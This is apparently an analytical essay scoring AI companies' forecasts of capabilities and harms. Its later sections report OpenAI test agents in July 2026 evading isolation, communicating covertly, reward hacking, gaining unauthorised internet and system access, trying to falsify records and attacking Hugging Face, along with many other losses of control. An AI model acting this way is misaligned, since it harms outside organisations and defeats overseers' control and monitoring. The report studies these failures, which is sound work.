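Here C is the computing power used in training and L(C) is the resulting loss. The loss can't fall below the constant c, however much computing power is used, because part of any text is unpredictable. The rest of the loss, aCᵇ, shrinks as C grows because b is negative.

To fit the curve, researchers train several small models in the same way and record the computing power and final loss of each. They look for the value of c that puts the points on a straight line when they plot the logarithm of L − c against the logarithm of C. The slope of that line gives b and its height gives a. Then they extend the line to the computing power of the big run.

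Suppose four small models are trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computing power and end with losses of 3.00, 2.60, 2.28 and 2.02. If loss cannot fall below a floor of 1, the parts above the floor are 2.00, 1.60, 1.28 and 1.02, so every tenfold increase in computing power cuts that part by a fifth. A model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest of these is four more tenfold increases away, which leaves 1.02 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.42 above the floor and gives a predicted loss of 1.42.

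The predicted loss depends heavily on the assumed floor. A forecaster who assumed no floor could fit the four small models to within about 0.03 but would predict a loss of 1.20 for the big run. OpenAI's fitted curve closely matched GPT-4's actual loss, which is fairly impressive given how far it extrapolated.

Loss doesn't say much about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted pass rates on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems,

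−log(pass rate) ≈ αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar formula, with the model's size in place of computing power. A model writes its answer piece by piece, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. If the loss on every piece falls towards zero as a power of the model's size, and at the same rate, then so does the negative logarithm of the product. The derivation also assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than any other.

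Under this formula, steady progress can look like a sudden jump to someone who watches only the pass rate. If a model passes 1% of the time and each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log(pass rate), the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%.

OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI graphed the result for only one group and described the others in words, so outsiders can't calculate an average error.

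Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable because the method works only if small models sometimes succeed. If a model's true pass rate is 1 in 10,000, a run of 100 attempts has only about a 1% chance of including a success. Without one, the measured pass rate is zero, and the method can't use it because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This seriously limits the method's use for safety, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that small models don't show at all.

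Trends can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did much better, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have got the direction wrong. Researchers were still working on such problems a year later, when *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) looked for ways to design tests whose results are easier to predict.

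OpenAI could make these forecasts because it had private data from its own small models. Keeping the forecasts private would probably not have made them more accurate. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

### Anthropic's investor deck

Anthropic made a much broader forecast in an investor pitch deck that leaked to TechCrunch in 2023. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

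Those models now exist, and no company seems to be too far ahead for its rivals to catch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, which would be less of a worry for a company with an unbeatable lead.

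But the deck referred to "companies", so the forecast could still hold if Anthropic and OpenAI both stay ahead of everyone else while competing with each other. The "subsequent cycles" have also barely started. The forecast is therefore unresolved, though the early evidence counts against its strongest reading.

Anthropic still tells investors something similar. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, transcribed a video the company made for investors in November 2026. In it, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. Multipliers combine, so with two fourfold discoveries each unit would do the work of 16. Brown argues that rivals would find this advantage hard to replicate.

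The deck was private, but it was also a sales document, and investors are more likely to fund a company if they believe competitors will soon be unable to catch up. So a private forecast isn't necessarily candid.

### How much code AI would write

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest.

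The best available check is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 release of internal data. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Eight months after Amodei's deadline, the share was very high but apparently still below 90%.

Anthropic's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts only lines that engineers merged into production and that the company can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some of Claude's work that the tracing misses, as well as automatically generated code.

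These details could easily decide whether the forecast looks right. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Anthropic traces 82 to Claude and misses another 6 that Claude wrote, while ordinary software generates 6 and people write 6. Claude's share is 82% by Anthropic's method, 88% counting all of Claude's lines, and 94% after also excluding the software-generated lines from the total.

Measured by merged code, the forecast was too early, probably by at least eight months. By the broader measure, it's hard to say how late the 90% arrived, because Anthropic's June release gives no date for it. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, the forecast was less accurate still, since Anthropic's engineers are surely among the heaviest users of its tools. But anyone who expected little change in 2025 was much further off than Amodei.

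Whether a forecast of adoption comes true depends on people as well as technology. Anthropic can make its own forecast come true by telling its engineers to use Claude, but it has far less control over whether a bank's programmers use it. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't translate directly into faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

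### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI made public its internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder reported that the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly, a measure of success much less specific than the dates.

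On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its research intern goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's figures show that its researchers do rely heavily on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices. Across the research organization, agents did 3.1 standard working days of work for every day a human worked. They also succeeded at a growing share of the tasks researchers gave them.

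The evidence that the agents work at the level of an intern is weaker. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Tasks that take a few days are presumably harder. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents did. Human interns need help too, so this evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its goal, but another judge could reasonably have reached a different verdict.

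A goal is also different from a forecast. OpenAI decides how many people and chips to assign to automated research, so meeting the date may show that it can carry out a plan rather than predict the future. And because the goal was public, the company had a reason to declare success on time.

Company decisions can also make forecast dates wrong. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for this kind of training on similar models fell by 59% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. An analyst who knew about the restrictions could easily have predicted a bigger slowdown than actually happened.

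The goal for 2028 may depend even more on such choices. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called the same weekend for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If they do slow down and OpenAI misses the date, the miss will be weak evidence of how well OpenAI forecasts.

OpenAI's report may also have shown outsiders when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Willison noticed that spending on agents had risen steeply from late July, and guessed that this was when access began. If so, a careful reader could infer this from the published data, but only about six weeks after it happened.

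### Anthropic's surprise at its own progress

When Anthropic released its internal data in June 2026, it added, "It's happening faster than we thought." The remark appears in the announcement, which Backlist's *Anthropic on Claude accelerating AI development and recursive self-improvement* (2026) reposted, not in the article itself. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their own successors.

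If the remark is sincere, people inside Anthropic underestimated the pace of progress, while Amodei overestimated it for code. Both can be true, since Amodei may not have shared everyone's expectations, and a forecast about code isn't a forecast about research. But nobody can score the private expectation, because someone who expected Claude to write 10% of merged code by May 2026 and someone who expected 60% would both have said that it reached 80% faster than they thought it would.

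The remark may also have been partly publicity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the release came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the figures on code suggested a helpful technology rather than a great leap.

Some of the data makes it believable that Anthropic was surprised. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the half year to May 2026. Anthropic could have recorded forecasts for these measures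 and published them afterwards to show how surprised it was.

The release also contains forecasts that people can check later. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year. It also suggested that in 2026 AI might be able to do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. The length of the software tasks that its models could complete had grown from about an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year, doubling every four months. At that rate it would reach about 96 hours a year later, or about 39 hours if progress returned to the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

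Even with a gap that large, measurement may not keep up well enough to show which trend held. METR, which runs the test, lacked harder tasks, so it could establish only that one of Anthropic's models managed at least 16 hours. Other forecasts are too vague to score. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that AI progress would speed up "in coming years", without saying by how much.

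### The threshold for automated AI research

In February 2026, one of the people who wrote Anthropic's new safety framework disclosed that the company's leaders saw a "reasonable probability" of crossing the next thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons within two years.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers models that could replace its research staff, but the company can also meet it if AI helps double the speed of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. A substantial part of the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" such a doubling, so it can meet the threshold by forecasting one.

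In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

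METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

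This is the most direct comparison available between private and public versions of the same judgment. The central estimates were consistent, but the public version left out an important part of the uncertainty. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" in August would reasonably have expected more time before the threshold than someone who read "plausible we do exceed" it. In this case, secrecy probably harmed outsiders' forecasts more than Anthropic's own.

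Anthropic then changed its public position quickly. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. The day before, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain.

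Anthropic missed an acceleration while it was happening, even with its private data. Much of the evidence arrives late, because a new model's higher test scores appear only after the faster research that produced it is over. That is a good reason to let the expectation of an acceleration trigger the threshold.

The February forecast is also hard to score because another forecast settled it. The November filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted, including, Zinner notes, forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders may never be able to tell if its future models turn out worse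 than it expected.

Access to the data wouldn't settle every disagreement. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated how much its models' progress had sped up on an index that combines many tests. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if Anthropic dated the change from Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it dated the change from the next model, Opus 4.6. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times, with a range from roughly 1.3 (well below the threshold) to roughly 3 (well above it).

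Asking employees doesn't solve the problem either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticizing its sample size and wording and noting that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

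On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on its investigation or seen the unredacted report. METR's published conclusions were apparently enough for an informed reader to reach Anthropic's answer without most of the underlying data.

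The leadership's two-year forecast looks good, but nobody can give it a Brier score without knowing what number the leaders meant by a "reasonable probability". Anthropic also revised its thresholds after February, so the threshold it met in November isn't exactly the one the leaders had in mind.

Wording could still cause disputes. The forecasting service FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or will activate equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch doesn't count the November announcement, because that concerned the whole company rather than a particular model, but under another reasonable definition it would count and the event would already have happened.

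### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecast | Private when made? | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: GPT-4's final loss | Yes, until March 2023 | Very close to the prediction | Accurate |
| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: pass rates on most of a coding test | Yes, until March 2023 | Close in five of six groups of problems | Mostly accurate; too high for the easiest problems |
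| Anthropic, 2023: nobody will catch the companies with the best 2025–26 models | Yes, until it leaked | Anthropic and OpenAI still compete closely | Unresolved |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | No | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026 | Too early |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | No, though it began as an internal goal | OpenAI announced success in September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
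| Anthropic, before June 2026: unstated expectations about its rate of progress | Yes | Faster than it expected | Too slow, by an unknown amount |
| Anthropic's leaders, February 2026: may cross further thresholds within two years | No, once a staff member disclosed it | AI research threshold met in November 2026 | Consistent, but too vague to score |

The companies' most accurate forecasts were of test scores. OpenAI had a formula, measurements from similar models and a clear way to check the answer. Dates were harder to forecast, partly because a company has to decide when a capability counts as having arrived. Adoption forecasts are harder still to judge, since the same codebase can give quite different percentages depending on how adoption is measured.

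Company insiders have erred in both directions. Amodei expected change too soon, while Anthropic's staff were apparently surprised by how quickly it came. Public forecasts may tend to be too bold and private ones too cautious, but the record contains only one clear error of each kind, and the private one is just a remark.

The two most accurate forecasts were private, but they were also the only forecasts of test scores. The other private forecasts, the unresolved claim in the investor deck and the expectations that turned out too slow, were hardly better than the public ones. Accuracy probably depends much more on whether a forecast predicts a test score or a change in how people work than on whether it is secret.

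There are too few cases to show whether secrecy affects accuracy. Suppose that three private forecasts were all right and three public ones were all wrong. If three of the six were bound to be right and secrecy made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of this result. The real record is far less clear-cut. To reliably detect a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy, researchers would need about 290 forecasts of each kind. The two groups would also have to be equally difficult to forecast, and nobody could have selected the forecasts based on how they turned out.

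A better test would compare what a company predicts privately with what it tells the public about the same question on the same day, as METR could do with the August risk report. This would show whether publication changes the forecast, without differences in question difficulty affecting the comparison. To also learn whether outside criticism would improve the private forecast, a company would have to record its forecast, show its evidence to outside experts, and record a revised forecast before the outcome is known.

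## Company forecasts of harm set against what happened

Forecasts of harm are harder to score than capability forecasts, but outsiders can compare a few of them with what happened. The oldest case with a reasonably clear outcome is from 2019, when OpenAI decided a language model was too risky to release in full.

### GPT-2 and the misuse that came later

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. OpenAI warned in the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). It gave no probabilities and said it wasn't sure that withholding the full model was the right decision.

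OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to the full model, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a weak test of its forecast, because the warning was about the full model and most people had only had access to the smaller ones.

GPT-3 provided a better test of OpenAI's forecasts because customers used this much more capable model on the company's own servers, where it could see what they did. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*, OpenAI's March 2022 review of that experience, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse. Their purposes were much more varied than disinformation and included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Both had been less prominent in OpenAI's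 early risk assessments than political influence campaigns.

OpenAI foresaw some of the harms that occurred, including spam, which was on its 2019 list, but it misjudged how common each would be. The company had designed its first rules and detection systems around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content, so it had to adapt them as other cases turned up.

The review may also have understated how common disinformation was, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught. A government's propaganda unit is probably better at hiding than someone selling fake pills, and it could also run a freely available model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not detect it. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience. The 2019 warning about disinformation therefore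 looks partly right, but early and somewhat exaggerated.

OpenAI made this mistake even though its expectations drew on outside research as well as its own. Both sets of research concentrated on disinformation. People who run email filters would probably have made different mistakes, because they had spent years blocking advertisements for dubious medicines.

### Warnings about biology and cyberattacks

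In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began warning that their upcoming models might cross capability thresholds. Both later released models with the stronger safeguards they associated with those thresholds.

| Warning | Model that later got the stronger safeguards | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, mainly because of biology | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 months |
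| OpenAI, February 2025, with its deep research tool: models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI, December 2025: it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 2 months |

All three warnings were public and gave people inside and outside the companies some time to prepare. One person who helped write Anthropic's current safety framework credits the previous framework with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made that cooperation easier to get. The same person was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

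The warnings are weak evidence that the companies forecast accurately, because neither company said that its model had definitely crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed it but would be cautious. The companies had therefore partly predicted how cautious they would be, which was their own decision.

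When a company announces safeguards as a precaution, that is only weak evidence that its model is dangerous. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model can give novices dangerous help. The company applies safeguards to every model that can, but because its tests are inconclusive, it also applies them to 60% of the models that can't. When the company announces the safeguards, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 42%. Someone who predicted the announcement would look like a good forecaster of danger, even though the model more likely than not can't give such help.

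In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, the same co-author of its framework wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, but also couldn't make a good enough case that it was low. The framework's original designers had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold, but found a wide range of uncertainty instead. A company that expects severe restrictions once it declares a threshold crossed also has a reason to keep its models' status uncertain.

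The best direct evidence on biology came the same month from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

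About 5% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference far from statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

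The trial's result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the companies' warnings were false alarms. So few people in either group completed the core set that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 7% to 13%, the trial would have had less than a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, AI would have had to raise the rate to about 22%. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, which are much weaker than today's, and it provides little evidence about people who already have some training.

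The trial by Hong and colleagues does show why a company shouldn't rely only on tests that people take at a desk. In a trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Handling cells and equipment is a different skill from writing a plan. Laboratory scientists outside the companies could have told them this and run more trials like that of Hong and colleagues before the companies had to decide about their safeguards.

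### The attack on Hugging Face

Cybersecurity has produced much clearer evidence than biology. OpenAI had predicted that its models would soon be able to break into well-defended systems, and had implied when describing its research that models being tested would stay inside the test environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments.

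In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. During the test, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack confirmed the warning about what models would be able to do, but OpenAI failed to contain them despite the assurance that it could.

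METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed much of what happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The worst of the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

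Warning signs had appeared over the previous two months. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents began leaving notes for each other in mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began.

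OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The California Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework calls for. OpenAI's timeline largely supports the charge that it missed signs. On 27 June, though, staff did notice and investigate, and wrongly concluded that the test could continue.

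OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Yet one team had seen a message board in May, and responders had seen one in June. This closely resembles the hidden-profile experiments. Publishing more would not have directly fixed the problem, because the warning hadn't reached the leaders within OpenAI who most needed it.

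Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI's report covers the alerts that came before a disaster, but outsiders don't know how many similar alerts came to nothing. If only one alert in 50 leads to serious trouble, staff who dismiss every alert will be right 98% of the time, but even a 2% chance could justify pausing a test for a few days, because a pause does far less harm than an attack on another company. The staff on call may therefore have made a poor decision even if their forecast was reasonable.

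Hugging Face helped OpenAI work out what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched. California gives Hugging Face more of the credit than OpenAI does, but in both accounts OpenAI had failed to work out what happened by itself in a week, and openly exchanging evidence with Hugging Face settled it within a day.

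### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages that misled other agents. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because California is mostly describing a type of harm, while OpenAI is describing a particular failure.

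The type of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's report describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers didn't intend, as a long-standing problem that the company has studied for years. Other companies had seen similar behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported in July that Anthropic had found agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. If the companies had shared such reports early, each could have learned from many more cases than its own.

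The particular failure was much harder to foresee, even for experts outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had read OpenAI's first public statement before the investigation began, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) lists five things she still got badly wrong. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not hundreds working together. She had not expected so much communication, or agents that would risk failing their own tasks to help the others. She had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and had not expected serious attempts to falsify the records of what they had done. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* similarly wrote that people had long ago predicted deceptive, ruthless behavior in general, but not the details.

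Companies can take precautions against harm without predicting its details. A combination of events that is rare in any one run can also be likely across many runs. Suppose three conditions each occur independently in one run out of 20. All three will coincide in only one run out of 8,000, but if a company runs 30,000 agents, there is a 98% chance of this happening at least once. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.

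The conditions weren't very rare either. Agents had been sending each other messages since May. Impossible tasks were also common. Another LessWrong reader pointed out METR's estimate that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym couldn't be broken into in the intended way. The experts who built the test had suspected that some tasks might be impossible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. It could have learned about the impossible tasks from the test's builders before it started.

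The outside investigators also explained the attack differently from OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers, before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they wrongly expected it to catch them cheating. A company that blames the attack on stealing answers might hide its answers better and predict that such attacks will stop, even though these agents could already produce correct answers.

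METR's investigation can't establish how good OpenAI's foresight was. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of the attack, and used often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, although METR said its report disclosed any redaction important to the conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had investigated the incident. What outsiders know about the early signs therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own timeline and California's allegations. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave its agents, so outsiders can't judge whether those instructions made an attack more likely.

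### Nineteen published incidents and more than 80 admitted ones

To predict future incidents, forecasters need to know how many have already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI published six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A month later, California sued the company, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, and revealed that OpenAI had told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

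An outsider who relied on the October figure would have known of fewer than a quarter of the incidents. The published share had risen to about a third by the time of the lawsuit, when the attorney general's office counted 27 published incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

OpenAI may not have been hiding all the other incidents in October, since it did not discover some of its incidents when they happened. It rated two of the four it published in mid-October "critical", but did not find or disclose them until months after they occurred. The two totals may also differ because California counts losses of control during testing, while OpenAI publishes cases of what it calls misalignment, and one published case could cover several losses of control. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information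 about all the incidents, so the state may not be able to match the two lists.

How much the gap harms outsiders' forecasts depends on which incidents are missing. Suppose 8 of 80 incidents are serious. If a company publishes 19 incidents, including all 8 serious ones, outsiders will know the exact number of serious incidents but will think 42% of incidents are serious rather than 10%. If it publishes 19 at random, they will probably hear of only about two serious ones and badly underestimate the danger. Minor incidents are useful too, because they may show a pattern before anyone gets hurt. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May, for example, would have looked minor at the time.

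OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behavior. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

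OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than it had to tell outsiders at the time, and its report is the main source on the company's own mistakes. But it published nearly all of this after the attack, so the material reveals little about how well the company had assessed the danger beforehand. If every major AI company has identified the problem, it is also harder to argue that this type of harm was unexpected.

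### A forecast that closes in October 2027

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Many top researchers and executives believed one was inevitable at some point.

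OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the insiders, because a company can sensibly rehearse for an event it considers unlikely while its employees privately think the event is likely. The exercises therefore show what the companies worry about but not how likely they think it is.

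The forecast is specific enough to score if someone first fixes the definition. Curi describes the expected event as large in scale, most likely a cyberattack, and severe enough to cut off access to financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin with agents escaping from a company's tests or with a person misusing an available model. A reasonable rule would count the forecast as a hit if all of the following happen:

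- at least a million people lose access to one of these services for a day or more;
- a government or the affected organization concludes that AI agents caused the loss, or that the attacker relied heavily on AI;
- the loss begins by 9 October 2027, even if the investigation finishes later.

The size and length of the outage are arbitrary, but someone has to choose them before the event. Otherwise, people who expected a catastrophe could point to any serious hack, and people who didn't could dismiss all but the very worst. The Hugging Face attack would not count under this rule because it came before the forecast and because it didn't cut the public off from anything. Nor would the theft Curi describes, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the details of tens of thousands of customers from South Korean banks. The July 2024 outage, in which a faulty CrowdStrike software update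 crashed millions of computers, was large enough but had nothing to do with AI.

It makes more sense to treat the forecast as covering the whole year up to 9 October 2027 than to start on 9 April, as "six to 12 months" literally implies. It would be silly to mark the insiders wrong because an attack came early, in February.

The insiders also gave no probabilities, and their views could differ a lot. If the risk stays the same from month to month, someone who sees a 50% chance of a major event by April should see a 75% chance by October, while someone who sees a 50% chance by October should see only a 29% chance by April. Either might tell a reporter that they expect something within six to 12 months.

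It's also unclear how much weight to give the number of insiders who agree. Axios didn't publish how many it asked or how many disagreed, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Colleagues who have read the same incident reports are likely to make the same mistakes. But insiders may know about incidents that the public doesn't, and the gap between 19 and 80 suggests there was a lot to know in October.

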